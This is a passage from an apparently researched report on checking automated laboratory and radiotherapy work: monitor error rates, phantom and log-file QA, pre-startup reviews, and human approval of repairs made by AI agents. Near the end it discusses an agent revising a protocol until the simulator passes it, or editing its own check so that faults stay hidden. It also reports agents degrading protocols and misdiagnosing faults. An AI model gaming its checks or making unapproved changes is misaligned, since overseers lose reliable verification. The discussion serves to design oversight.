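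Faults can also be much rarer than 1%. In *Localization, inspection, and reasoning (LIRA) module for autonomous workflows in self-driving laboratories* (Zhou, Veeramani and colleagues, 2025), a vision-language model checked whether a robot had placed racks and plates correctly, and made 5 errors in 200 staged tests. The robot completed 600 pick-ups and insertions without a failure, which puts its failure rate below about 0.5%. If the model wrongly rejected 2.5% of good placements, more than four in five of its alarms would be false.

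General-purpose models may need special training for this work. In *LabRobFail*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested models on simulated accidents in a chemistry laboratory. GPT-5.4 was right 52% of the time about whether anything had gone wrong, while a smaller model trained on such accidents reached 91%. The trained model's accuracy fell to 71% with unfamiliar objects and scenes, and it could be lower still in a real laboratory because the model learned entirely from simulation.

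*Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026), a review, points out that when a laboratory monitor detects something unusual, it has to distinguish an execution fault from a valid negative result and from an ambiguous measurement. If a sample well on the PCR plate gives no signal, the gene may be absent, or the pipette tip may have been empty. The review recommends keeping the monitor's miss rate and false-accept rate with the record of each run, so that later users of the data can judge how far to trust a "no fault found" result.

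### A camera check before the run

A camera can also inspect the deck in time to fix it. *A Passive AI System for Verifying Physical State on Automated Liquid Handlers* (Qiu, Kamrany and colleagues, 2026) describes software that uses a webcam to identify the equipment in each position on an Opentrons Flex and compares it with the layout the protocol requires. In a test on a correctly loaded deck, 95.1% of the labels that had to match exactly did.

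That test used 29 pictures of a single setup. In at least 15 of them, the software confused one metal block with a similar one and reported a mismatch on a correct deck. This confusion caused most of its errors. The researchers haven't yet measured how often the software catches real loading mistakes.

The software can't stop a run, so an operator has to notice the warning and act on it. It also doesn't measure volumes or detect a missing tube. If the water and the DNA are in identical tubes in the same rack, the deck will look correct even if they are swapped.

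## Evidence from radiotherapy on checking machine instructions against approved plans

Radiotherapy clinics routinely compare a machine's instructions with the plan a doctor approved, and researchers have measured how well these comparisons work. The plan shows how much radiation each part of the patient's body should receive. Software turns it into instructions for a linear accelerator, the machine that produces the beam. Many clinics then deliver the treatment to a phantom, an object that stands in for the body, before they treat the patient.

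Most of the studies concern intensity-modulated radiotherapy (IMRT), in which the strength of the beam varies across the target. The machine shapes the beam with a multileaf collimator, two facing rows of metal leaves that slide separately to change the opening. In *Comparison of log file‐based and measurement‐based QA for detecting MLC positional errors*, Kim, Kang and Choi (2025) tested a collimator with 120 leaves, some only 2.5 mm wide. A doctor can judge a picture of the dose but can't check all the leaf positions by eye.

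### A plan saved without its leaf positions

In March 2005, St. Vincent's Hospital in Manhattan was treating Scott Jerome-Parks for tongue cancer, Walt Bogdanich reported in The New York Times in January 2010. After the first few sessions, the doctor asked for a revised plan that would better protect his patient's teeth.

The planning software had to save the amount of radiation in each beam, an image of the treatment area and the instructions for the collimator. It crashed while the physicist was saving the revised plan. She chose to save the changes when prompted, but didn't realise that the collimator instructions were missing. The doctor approved the plan soon after noon, and treatment began about half an hour later.

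Without instructions, the collimator stayed wide open, and on three consecutive days the beams hit Jerome-Parks's neck from the base of the skull to the larynx. The hospital normally tested a new plan before the first treatment, but the physicist ran this test only after the third. The test immediately showed that the collimator was open. Jerome-Parks had received about seven times the prescribed dose, and he died in 2007, aged 43.

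The doctor saw no sign of the fault when approving the plan. According to training material from the International Atomic Energy Agency, the software calculated the dose picture from the beam intensities and didn't need the leaf positions. The doctor therefore approved a picture based on a different part of the file from the one the machine used. A hash computed at approval would have matched on the day of treatment, because the leaf positions were already missing when the doctor approved the plan.

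*Chasing Zero Harm in Radiation Oncology* reports that official recommendations used to allow clinics to run the test at any point within the first three sessions. After the national press reported serious harm to a patient, the recommendations strongly urged clinics to run it before the first session.

### Phantom tests and the gamma score

*Tolerance limits and methodologies for IMRT measurement-based verification QA* (Miften, Olch et al., 2018) describes the usual test. After the doctor approves the plan, the planning software calculates the dose its beams would produce in a phantom, which is usually a block of plastic with radiation detectors in or around it. The physicist then irradiates the phantom and compares the measured dose with the calculated one.

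The phantom test can't show that the plan suits the patient. If someone has outlined the tumour in the wrong place, the machine will deliver the wrong treatment accurately and the plan will still pass. The test also doesn't check how the patient lies on the table. Because most of these phantoms have the same density throughout, it usually doesn't check how well the software allows for bone and air either.

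Comparing two doses point by point sounds simple, but the dose may drop steeply at the edge of a tumour. There, a harmless shift of a millimetre produces a large difference in dose. The gamma test allows for this by combining the difference in dose with the distance between points. For one measured point and one point in the plan:

Γ = √(r²/Δd² + δ²/ΔD²)

Here r is the distance between the points and δ is the difference in dose. Δd and ΔD are the largest distance and dose difference that the clinic accepts, commonly 2 mm and 3%. The software calculates Γ for every nearby point in the plan and keeps the smallest value, called γ. The measured point passes if γ is 1 or less.

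Suppose the plan calls for 100% of the prescribed dose at some point but the phantom receives 96%. The planned dose falls by 3 percentage points per millimetre in one direction. At the same spot, r is 0 and δ is 4%, so Γ is 4/3, or 1.33. One millimetre away, the plan calls for 97%, so δ is only 1%:

Γ = √(1²/2² + 1²/3²) = 0.60

No other point gives a noticeably lower value, so γ is 0.60 and the point passes. The software treats the difference mostly as a small shift.

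Miften and colleagues recommend that at least 95% of points pass, excluding those that receive less than 10% of the dose. If fewer than 95% pass, the physicist should look for a cause. If fewer than 90% pass, the clinic should not use the plan unless the failures are in places where they don't matter to the patient.

This pass rate has the same weakness as the fitness score for aligning logs with plans. A plan could score 95% with all its failed points in the spinal cord. Miften and colleagues therefore want physicists to look at where points failed and by how much. With criteria of 3% and 2 mm, a point with a γ of 1.01 barely fails, while a γ of 1.5 can mean a 4.5% error in dose.

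The pass rate also depends on which software calculates it. The same group sent identical test data to makers of gamma programs, and five replied. For one real treatment plan, with limits of 2% and 2 mm, the correct pass rate was 93.0%. Three programs gave 92.1%, one gave 88.7% and one gave 87.2%. A clinic with a cut-off of 90% would have accepted the plan with three of the programs and rejected it with the other two.

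### How many bad plans the tests catch

To measure recall, researchers need some other way of knowing which plans were bad. In the United States, a national auditing group, the Imaging and Radiation Oncology Core (IROC), provides one by sending phantoms shaped like parts of the body to clinics that want to join cancer trials. The clinic scans the phantom, plans a treatment, delivers it to the phantom and sends the phantom back to IROC, which reads the detectors inside it.

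Many clinics fail tests in which they irradiate a head-and-neck phantom. *Quality Assurance for Clinical Trials* reports 1,139 of these irradiations between 2001 and 2011, of which 82% met the criteria, which allowed errors of up to 7% in dose and 4 mm in position. The pass rate rose from about 69% to 91% over the period. With a 5% dose limit, 69% of all the irradiations would have passed.

In *Institutional Patient-specific IMRT QA Does Not Predict Unacceptable Plan Delivery* (2014), Kry and colleagues compared the clinics' own tests with this audit for 855 irradiations. The clinics' tests had flagged between 2% and 18% of the deliveries that failed the audit, depending on how the researchers interpreted the results. Across different test methods, the share flagged ranged from 3% to 54%. No pass mark gave both a good detection rate and few false alarms.

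The audit covers more than the clinics' tests do, including the scan and the positioning of the phantom, but a later comparison makes this a less convincing explanation for their different results. In *Independent recalculation outperforms traditional measurement-based IMRT QA methods in detecting unacceptable plans* (2019), Kry's group tested a second program that recalculates the dose from the plan file, using IROC's own models of the machines. In a conference summary, Kry reports that it caught 72% of failing plans, compared with 6% for the clinics' measurements. When a failing plan was compared with an acceptable one, recalculation rated the failing plan worse about 79% of the time and measurement did so about 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Both methods did poorly at finding modest errors.

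The recalculation used only the plan file, so it couldn't have detected a misplaced phantom or a faulty leaf. Its success suggests that many of the failures came from errors in the clinics' own dose calculations. In the terms used for the PCR plate, these were mostly wrong plans, with little drift.

A phantom test should also catch a wrong dose calculation, because it measures the real dose. But some ways of running the test can hide the error. If a physicist rescales the measured dose to match the plan at one point, a uniform overdose no longer shows. Miften and colleagues advise against this rescaling. They also advise against adding up the dose from all the beams on a detector that always faces them, because errors can cancel out.

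Another estimate comes from an experiment by Lehmann and colleagues, described in *A pathway away from measurement‐based patient‐specific QA* (Barnes, 2025). They copied a spine treatment plan and put deliberate errors into some of the copies. Seventeen centres each tested 12 plans without knowing which had errors. Seven centres passed a total of 17 plans that would have raised the dose to the spinal cord by more than 5%. Four of those centres passed a total of six plans that would have raised it by more than 10%.

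### What several checks catch together

Clinics have many other checks, including reviews by a second physicist, X-ray images of the patient in position, and a pause before the beam goes on. Ford and colleagues estimated the value of each in *Quality Control Quantification (QCQ)*, published in 2012. They took 4,407 incident reports from two clinics, none involving harm to a patient, and selected the 292 that could have been most serious. They then judged which of 15 common checks could have detected each incident.

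| Check | Serious incidents it could have caught |
|---|---|
| Physicist's review of the plan | 63% |
| Any other single check | Less than 50% |
| Phantom test before treatment | 1.4%, as Barnes reports it |
| Best combination of seven checks | 97% |

Adding more checks to the best seven made no difference. The phantom test was not among them.

These percentages depend heavily on judgement. In an earlier analysis of 250 near misses, *A Quantification of the Effectiveness of Standard QA Measures at Preventing Errors* (2011), Ford, Terezakis and colleagues put the figure for dose images taken during treatment at 83%. The 2012 figure for the same check is below 50%. Elekta, which makes radiotherapy equipment, partly funded the earlier work. Both analyses put the phantom test near the bottom, but incident reports contain only errors that somebody noticed. They would omit a slight dose error that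 only a phantom test could detect if the clinic's test missed it.

The estimates also assume that people carry out each check perfectly. In *The effectiveness of pretreatment physics plan review for detecting errors*, Gopan, Zeng and colleagues (2016) report that reviewers caught 47 (38%) of the 125 potentially serious errors that reached the physicist's review and were detectable there.

That difference has a large effect when checks are combined. Suppose a clinic has seven independent checks, each able to catch 40% of errors. Together they could catch 1 − 0.6⁷, or 97%, which happens to match the 2012 result. If each check in practice finds only 38% of what it could, it catches about 15% of errors, and the seven together catch about 68%. Real checks aren't fully independent, so the true figure could be lower.

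Gopan and colleagues examined 81 events from an international database and found that a plan review could have detected 66. For 23 of these, the reviewer would have needed to compare the settings stored for the treatment machine with those in the plan. Software could make that comparison for every patient. But at their own institution, 166 of 522 serious near misses began after the plan review, so it could not have detected them.

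### Machine logs and worn parts

A radiotherapy machine repeatedly records its leaf positions, its angle and the amount of radiation during a session. Software can compare this log with the plan, as it can with a pipetting robot's log. If the physicist first runs the treatment without the patient, the software can make this comparison before anyone is exposed.

Rangaraj, Zhu and colleagues (2013) describe 18 months of such checks in *Catching errors with patient-specific pretreatment machine log file analysis*. In 912 comparisons of a machine's executed instructions with the plan, their program found 14 errors, about one in 65, that affected the dose and needed someone to intervene. The causes were operating mistakes, flawed planning and data that had changed during transfer between computers. The researchers thought dose measurements would probably have missed these errors. The program also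 reported minor errors in 174 other comparisons, some of them false alarms. Nobody knows how many errors the program missed, so the study gives no recall.

The number of errors counted depends on the tolerance. *A multi-institution evaluation of MLC log files and performance in IMRT delivery* reported that 49% of treatments with a rotating machine had an average leaf error above 0.5 mm, but none had one above 1 mm.

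The copy of the plan that the software uses also matters. *Efficient MLC quality assurance using a virtual picket fence test* warns that log checks can't detect transfer errors, although Rangaraj and colleagues found some. The likely explanation is that a log often contains both the positions the machine was told to reach and the ones it recorded. If the data changed on the way to the machine, both sets will be wrong and will agree. Comparing the log with the original plan would expose the change.

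A more serious limitation is that the leaf positions in the log come from the machine's own sensors. *A clinically observed discrepancy between image-based and log-based MLC positions* (2016) describes a treatment in which the log showed no error, but a researcher looking at images taken during the session happened to notice a leaf 1.3 mm from its planned position.

Kim and colleagues deliberately reproduced this kind of fault. In their machine, a motor turns a long screw, and a nut connects the screw to the leaf. They wore down some nuts with sandpaper, damaged the threads in others and fitted two old motors. Then they compared the log with images of the beam.

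| Fault | Amount of wear | Largest error in the log | Largest error in the images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worn nut surface | 0.58 mm | 0.05 mm | 0.48 mm |
| Worn nut surface | 0.81 mm | 0.08 mm | 0.86 mm |
| Worn nut surface | 0.98 mm | 0.09 mm | 1.04 mm |
| Worn nut surface | 1.22 mm | 0.14 mm | None, because an interlock stopped the beam |
| Worn thread | 0.45 mm | 0.07 mm | 0.34 mm |
| Old motor | Not a distance | 0.06 mm | 0.03 mm |

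A worn nut leaves slack between the screw and the leaf, so the leaf can slip while the motor's position remains correct. The errors were largest when the leaf moved in line with gravity.

The researchers then delivered 15 real plans with the worn parts in place. Doses recalculated from the logs differed from normal by less than 0.2%, and every point passed the gamma test. But measurements showed local differences of up to 15% in breast treatments and 7.4% in prostate treatments, and Kim and colleagues conclude that clinics still need measurements. The measured gamma pass rates still averaged 98.4% and 98.9%, well above the usual limit of 95%, so a physicist who looked only at the pass rate would have accepted the worn machine whether the rate came from logs or measurements.

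Research in 2026 extended log checks to treatments that change while they are running. Yuan, Cheung and Lee (2026), in *Log file‐based patient‐specific quality assurance for MR‐guided radiation therapy*, worked with a machine that pauses the beam when the patient moves. Each pause can split one planned step into several logged ones, so their software has to process the pieces before comparing them with the plan. In *Retrospective log‐based quality assurance of real‐time MLC adaptation*, researchers identified leaf errors in past treatments from the logs of a machine that follows the patient's breathing, then measured the effect with a phantom on a moving platform. In *Performance evaluation of the binary MLC system*, Han, Meer and colleagues, two of whom work for the manufacturer, found from daily logs that a newer machine sometimes skipped positions where it should have fired, without a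 meaningful change in dose.

### Should clinics still measure every plan?

Barnes argues that clinics don't necessarily need to. He proposes three separate checks instead. A second program would check the dose calculation, logs would help check the transfer of data, and regular tests would check the machine, including its moving parts. He warns against using logs to test the machine itself, for the reasons Kim and colleagues demonstrate.

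Some clinics already measure less. A recent British survey that Barnes cites found that centres measured from 1% to 100% of their plans, and 23% of respondents said they had never changed a plan because of a result. *Enhancing patient‐specific quality assurance in MR‐guided radiation therapy* describes a newer treatment for which phantom tests are impractical because the machine needs a new plan at every session to follow changes in the tumour.

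There are also good arguments for phantom tests. Miften and colleagues point out that three American professional bodies strongly recommend checking each patient's plan. The Canadian Organization of Medical Physicists (COMP) says in its guidance that a single measurement verifies the calculated dose, whether the machine can deliver the beam and, indirectly, whether the data arrived properly. The Jerome-Parks case supports this, because the phantom test exposed the effect of a failed save without the physicist having to suspect one.

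Defenders of phantom testing also say that many clinics do it badly. Barnes cites two studies, by Dunn and colleagues and by Xia and colleagues, in which phantom tests detected important errors when the tolerances were suitable. Miften and colleagues recommend limits as tight as 1% and 1 mm for finding subtle faults. Sun Nuclear's *Addressing Misconceptions on IMRT QA* (2021) lists the belief that recalculation is superior as a misconception, but the company sells phantom-testing equipment.

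*Patient‐specific quality assurance at the Heidelberg Ion Beam Therapy Center* reports pass rates above 90% over ten years and suggests that fewer measurements might be enough if the machine tests continue. That may be right for Heidelberg, but a high pass rate doesn't show that the measurements catch errors, because a test with a recall of 6% would also pass nearly everything.

The evidence favours recalculation for finding wrong dose calculations, and at least an occasional physical measurement for finding faults in the machine. It's less clear that every patient needs a measurement. A worn nut affects all the patients on a machine, so a weekly test could find it. A failed save affects only one plan, so that plan has to be checked.

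### How laboratory robots differ

Machine logs can miss physical faults in both fields, since a worn nut or a missing pipette tip can leave the log looking normal. Reviewers outside radiotherapy probably also miss errors they could have caught, because such misses depend on people's attention and have little to do with radiation.

Other parts of the radiotherapy system would be harder to copy. Thousands of clinics use the same few machine types and a common file format, so one organisation can build reference models and send every clinic the same phantom. By 2011, the head-and-neck phantom had gone to 763 institutions. Laboratories that own the same liquid handler could take part in a similar audit, perhaps with a plate of dyes. But a self-driving laboratory often has its own combination of machines, so an outside auditor would have no reference model for the whole setup.

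Repetition also makes phantom tests practical. A single rehearsal adds about 3% to the number of deliveries when a patient has 30 sessions with one plan, whereas a full rehearsal doubles the work for a laboratory that runs a protocol once. One test doesn't guarantee that later sessions will be the same, so *Validity of one‐time phantomless patient‐specific quality assurance in proton therapy* examines how reproducible the beam is.

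A phantom receives exactly the same beam as the patient will, whereas a robot's rehearsal with water leaves out the real liquid. Dose is also a single quantity that detectors can measure throughout the phantom. Laboratories have no equivalent of the gamma test. They could agree on a tolerance for volume, since a well with 3% too little water is only slightly wrong, but checking the percentage of wells within that tolerance would not detect a contaminated PCR control.

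Laboratories where software redesigns each experiment from the last result are most comparable to radiotherapy clinics giving treatments that need a new plan at every session. Those clinics can't rehearse each plan, so they recalculate it with a separate program, compare the machine's log with the plan after treatment, and test the machine on a fixed schedule. A laboratory could do the same if it had a second program that could predict the contents of each well from the robot's commands. Deck simulators already do part of this by tracking volumes.

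## Repairs after a failed check, renewed approval and the decision to start

A repair made after a failed check is a new change that nobody has approved, and it may disturb parts that other people have already inspected. Both points are easy to miss because the person making the repair usually believes it brings the plant or protocol closer to its design.

### Clearing a defect in a plant

Suppose the team walking the ammonia line finds the brass valve. The crew drains that section, unbolts the valve and fits the steel one shown on the drawing. The line now matches its approved design, so the repair needs no new management of change (MOC) review. The crew must still repeat the leak test, because it has opened two joints that had already passed.

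Now suppose the storeroom has no steel valve of the right size, and the foreman proposes a smaller one with a reducer on each side. The material is right, but the smaller valve restricts the flow, and the reducers aren't on the drawing. This is a design change, so it has to go back to management of change (MOC) before startup. If the crew fits the smaller valve only until the right one arrives, the insurance broker Marsh's *Pre-Startup Safety Review* (2016) recommends a pre-startup safety review (PSSR) before the temporary change and another after the crew restores the line.

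Someone could also clear the defect by changing the drawing to show brass, but the ammonia would still attack the valve. Changing a drawing to match the plant is sometimes reasonable, such as when a gauge works equally well on the other side of the pipe, but that decision belongs to the MOC reviewers, not to whoever is closing items on the defect list.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires field changes to go through controls that match those on the original design, and normally to be approved by the organisation that produced it. The original designers are more likely than a field crew to know why, for example, a valve has to be steel. FindLaw's *§ 10.72.146 Design control* gives a similar rule for storing spent nuclear fuel, under which a change to the conditions of a licence also needs the commission's prior approval.

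Someone still has to recognise that a repair is a design change. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE, 2022) warns that the need for a process safety review may not be obvious, and recommends that a skilled process safety practitioner sign off the initial screening. The American Society of Safety Professionals (ASSP) says operating procedures should set clear limits, so that field staff know which deviations need further review. For the ammonia line, the procedure might require review of any valve whose material, size, type or pressure rating differs from the drawing, which a fitter can check without knowing how ammonia affects brass.

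### Who may refuse startup

AIChE's *Pre-startup Safety Review (PSSR)*, a sample document for a fictional company, gives the area manager the final authority to start. When a change needs a PSSR, however, the manager can't use that authority until every member of the review team has signed, so one reviewer can hold up the startup.

Marsh lets the team reach one of three conclusions: the plant is ready, it is ready with some items to finish later, or it must not start until someone fixes certain items. A manager then makes the final decision, relying mainly on the team's findings for advice. The manager could start the plant against that advice, but the paperwork would show it. Marsh also treats the review as a handover, in which the group that will run the plant can refuse to accept it from the builders.

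The AIChE version gives better protection against schedule pressure, because a manager who is behind schedule can't overrule the reviewers. One overcautious reviewer could cause an expensive delay, but an explosion would usually cost more. A veto gives little protection, however, if reviewers are afraid to use it, and at Texas City people initialled checks that nobody had done.

The sample procedure also has the team inspect the plant just before startup, when it can see late repairs. But a date and initials are enough to close a defect, with a follow-up inspection only "if required". The University of Notre Dame's *Pre-Startup Safety Review (PSSR)* (2020) uses a similar form for campus equipment and spaces. Every "No" on the form needs a corrective action, and the team notes which actions must be complete before the user takes over.

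### Approving before or after simulation

If a PRISM protocol passes on its third simulated run, the language model has revised it twice since first submitting it. Hsu and colleagues therefore put human review after the simulation, so that a researcher can check that the model hasn't damaged the experiment while fixing the robot's movements.

They had good reason to worry about revisions. In an earlier stage of the same work, five models wrote PCR steps in English under four setups and could revise them up to three times. In 15 of the 20 combinations of model and setup, the model never reached a fully correct version, sometimes only because of formatting. Some revisions made the protocols worse by adding redundant steps, scaling volumes to impractical levels or changing actions that had been correct. GPT-5 succeeded in all four setups, so this may be less of a problem with current models.

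Reviewing after the simulation has a weakness of its own, because the reviewer may also make changes.

| Fault | Approve, then simulate | Simulate, then approve |
|---|---|---|
| The model drops a necessary step while fixing a collision | Gets through, because the reviewer saw an earlier version | The reviewer can catch it |
| The reviewer adds a step that sends the arm into a closed device | The simulation can catch it | Gets through |
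| The experiment makes no scientific sense | The reviewer can catch it before anyone spends time on simulation | The reviewer can catch it, but later |
| The code leaves the tip setting at its default | Gets through if the reviewer saw only the English protocol | Gets through unless the reviewer knows the default |
| A technician swaps the water and the DNA | Gets through | Gets through |

It is safest for both checks to pass on the same version, which a hash can confirm. A researcher could approve the English plan, let the model and the simulator work on the code, and then review everything that changed. If the researcher asks for another change, such as adding the missing peel step in one PRISM protocol, the new version goes back to the simulator. Showing the reviewer only the differences saves time, but they must be differences from the version the reviewer approved, not from the previous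 revision.

The reviewer also has to understand the differences. Briefly Bio's *Agents and Lab Automation* argues that most scientists can't read robot code, so showing it to them is a weak check. The company sells software that displays protocols in more familiar terms. It wants details such as tip tracking handled out of the user's view, which could hide the setting that ruins the PCR control.

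### How OpenAI and Ginkgo validated GPT-5's designs

In the protein experiments at Ginkgo, GPT-5 had to describe each plate in a fixed format. A program then checked the layout, the number and position of the controls, the number of repeats of each recipe, and whether each reagent was available in the requested volume. Smith and colleagues asked for twice as many designs as they needed because some failed this check.

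A laboratory with spare designs can discard one that fails a check instead of repairing it, so no unreviewed repair reaches the robot. This works when designs are cheap and interchangeable, but a chemical plant can't build two ammonia lines and discard the worse one.

The laboratory used three methods to choose among the valid designs:

| Rounds | Plates run | Method of selection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 242 | Another language model, in the role of a principal investigator, criticised each design and its justification |
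| 4 and 5 | 110 | Random choice |
| 6 | 128 | Scores for GPT-5's reasoning, using a rubric that human experts had written |

Smith and colleagues couldn't establish whether the model critic picked better designs. Some of the best recipes came from designs with low scores, and results kept improving without any scoring. But GPT-5 also received new tools and better ingredients in the fourth round, so the improvement is weak evidence about the critic. For the 110 randomly chosen plates, the program did most of the first checking, and people applied their judgement mainly through the rules they had given it.

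Ginkgo's staff wrote the robot protocols so that GPT-5 could work on recipes instead of debugging robot code. The staff also handled repairs, and when a flawed design exceeded the volume limit, they added a rule to the program to prevent this from happening again. The rule didn't catch the later unit-conversion bug, which was a different kind of mistake.

Another repair was made after GPT-5's notes recorded that repeats of the same recipe varied by more than 40%. Staff diluted some stock solutions and changed others, and the typical variation fell to 17%. Diluting a stock reduces how much of the ingredient each microlitre delivers, so the concentrations in the program have to be updated too, or a design could pass the check and still produce the wrong recipe. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) reports that protocol improvements and reagent handling required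 human oversight.

### Agents that repair their own work during a run

Coscientist, a chemistry system from 2023, was an early example of an agent equipped to correct its own errors. According to *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), the system let GPT-4 search documentation, run code and control laboratory equipment, and its developers called it semi-autonomous. An agent with those abilities can read an error message, look up the correct command and try again.

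Current agents can do this over several days, though they usually have more freedom in computation than at the bench. *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (2026) finds that, among the best-funded recent efforts, the systems that completed the whole research cycle without people did so only in computational work. *La Agente Óptima* shows the same contrast within one system. When a configuration error interrupted a computational search for laser molecules, the agent found the cause, patched its own code, tested the patch and continued unaided. When it worked with a real robot that mixes liquids and measures droplet shapes, an operator approved each revised campaign.

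The robot campaign also shows how a repair can hide a fault. The agent was looking for a mixture with a contact angle of 65°, and its program recorded every failed measurement as 180°, a very bad result. This kept the program running. But after the program assigned 180° to a mixture with more ethanol than the robot could prepare, the next eight suggestions all stayed below 20% ethanol. Two later failures, at 30% to 36% ethanol, were near the best results so far, and the false values steered the search away from that range too.

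The mixtures in those two failures were fine. A light had shifted slightly, so the camera software couldn't find the edge of the droplet. The experimenter worked this out but didn't tell the agent. The agent reviewed the results and concluded that a failed measurement should count as missing data. The operator approved a new campaign that retried a failed measurement up to twice and left the value blank if both retries failed.

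Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *BioAgent*, set stricter rules for physical repairs. Their two-armed robot prepares and washes plates for cell culture. After a failure, it may retry a step only if the conditions for that step still hold and the failed attempt hasn't spoiled anything. It may also restore the right conditions, using only skills that have already passed validation. If neither is possible, the run ends. A new recovery skill must go through training and validation before the robot can use it.

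| Task | Steps | Runs completed without recovery | Runs completed with recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparing a plate and loading the incubator | 20 | 27 of 50 | 33 of 50 |
| Washing a plate | 31 | 20 of 50 | 29 of 50 |

Chance could explain either improvement alone, but it is less likely to explain both. The robot still failed in more than a third of the runs with recovery.

### Four responses to a mismatch

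If a sensor reports that the PCR robot has no tip just before it draws up water for the control, the laboratory has at least four options.

| Response | On the PCR plate | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Halt | The robot stops and calls someone | The samples may spoil, and every false alarm interrupts a run |
| Return to the last safe state | The arm moves clear and the step starts again from the beginning | Impossible for some steps once liquid has moved |
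| Continue within stated limits | The robot tries up to two more tips | Someone has to choose the limits in advance, and may choose badly |
| Seek approval again | A researcher decides whether to run the plate without a valid control | The run waits, and a tired reviewer may agree without reading |

A robot that halts at every failure will often not finish a long protocol. Zhang and colleagues' results without recovery correspond to an average success rate of about 97% per step. At that rate, the robot would lose almost half of its 20-step runs, because 0.97²⁰ is about 0.54.

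A liquid transfer often can't be undone. If a tip clogs after delivering 12 of 20 microlitres, repeating the transfer leaves 32 microlitres in the well. The robot could add the missing 8 microlitres, but only if it has measured how much it already delivered. Zhang and colleagues' robot therefore has to account for the partial result before it retries.

Limits let a run continue without a person, as in the measurement campaign that *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* describes. When a useful change falls outside the limits, the laboratory needs a formal way to amend them. Otherwise someone will edit the number directly, as happened in that campaign.

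Approval takes time even when a reviewer is available. *La Agente Óptima* cites a catalysis study in which people spent 34.7 hours reasoning about 160 experiments, about 13 minutes each, while a language model took about one hour in total. But the model made silent reasoning errors that only human inspection caught. When the household robot system of Obi and colleagues finds a hazard for which it has no safety conditions, a quick answer from a person isn't enough, because someone has to write a new set before the task can go ahead.

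A person can also intervene remotely, as the graduate students in Sisson's article do from bed. *Toward Resilient Self-Driving Laboratories through Telerobotic Interventions* (2026) argues for laboratories that detect faults, recover from them and let people intervene, because failures can cause spills, damage or unexpected robot movements. Remote repairs need the same approval as any other repair, and the person making them may not see everything on the deck.

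### When stopping is dangerous

Stopping a program doesn't stop a chemical reaction. The mixture in the earlier example, which could heat itself by 250°C, could still heat up by 125°C if the cooling were turned off halfway through the reaction.

Engineers can make such a process safer to interrupt by adding one ingredient slowly, so that it reacts as it arrives. If only 5% of the energy is left in the vessel at any moment, the possible rise is:

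0.05 × 250 = 12.5°C

A safe halt would then close the feed valve but keep the stirrer and cooling running. An "all off" command would be worse, because unreacted material can collect while the stirrer is stopped. Restarting the stirrer can be dangerous for the same reason. At Yenkin-Majestic, solvent had collected above hot resin and turned to vapour when the stirrer came on.

Marsh recommends a PSSR after an emergency shutdown that leaves reactants in abnormal places. The federal rule probably wouldn't require one, since the design hasn't changed. But the operating procedure may be written for empty vessels, and after such a shutdown they still contain reactants.

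Laboratory work has milder versions of the problem. While a robot waits for a person, enzymes keep reacting and cells dry out, and an arm may stop while holding an open container. Reviewers should therefore approve the stopping procedure, including which equipment stays on, along with the experiment. A simulated run or dry run can test the stopping procedure by interrupting the protocol at several points.

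### Should software clear small mismatches alone?

One reason to let software make some repairs without renewed approval is that if a researcher has to approve every retry at picking up a tip, approval becomes a habit and the one important request looks like all the others. Software can also make limited repairs well. In *Autonomous adaptive spectral analysis with an LLM agent for self-driving laboratories* (2026), the usual analysis program failed on 20 of 203 light measurements. An agent recovered 16 of them by adjusting the program's settings within fixed bounds, and returned no value for the other four. It left the 183 successful results alone, and the program still calculated every number. However, nothing physical was at risk, and a researcher could redo the analysis later.

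The main argument against it is that someone has to decide which mismatches are trivial. A missing tip setting looks trivial but ruins the control. An agent can also misjudge the cause. *Failure as a Process* (2026) studied failed runs by coding agents, and in 24% of them the agent repaired the wrong problem. Those runs accounted for 39% of the wasted work, because the agent kept making plausible fixes for a fault that wasn't there. In a laboratory, each of those attempts could use up part of the sample. Limiting the number of attempts would help, since a long repair is a sign of a wrong diagnosis.

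Repeated repairs can also select for faults that the check can't detect, because an agent that revises a protocol until the simulator accepts it fixes only the errors the simulator can recognise. The problem is worse if the agent can edit the check. *AutoResearchClaw* (2026), a system for computational research, repairs its own failed experiments but measures the results with a program that the agent's code can't alter.

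Small repairs can add up, too. Suppose software is allowed to reduce a volume by up to 3% without approval, and each repair starts from the previous version. After ten 3% reductions, the volume is 0.97¹⁰, or 74%, of what the reviewer approved, although every repair was within the limit. Measuring the 3% limit from the approved volume prevents this.

There is also pressure to remove people from the process. *Molecular LLM Agents* (2026) ranks systems by how much of the research cycle they complete without a mandatory human decision, and counts a required protocol check before the instruments run as such a decision. By that measure, a laboratory that adds renewed approval after repairs becomes less autonomous, even if its results become more reliable.

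On balance, software should be allowed to make repairs that restore the approved state, such as picking up another fresh tip, if a person has listed them in advance and the software records each one. A repair that changes the approved state needs a person's approval, even if it looks small. If the tip rack is empty, the robot should request more tips, because reusing the old one would make this a new experiment.
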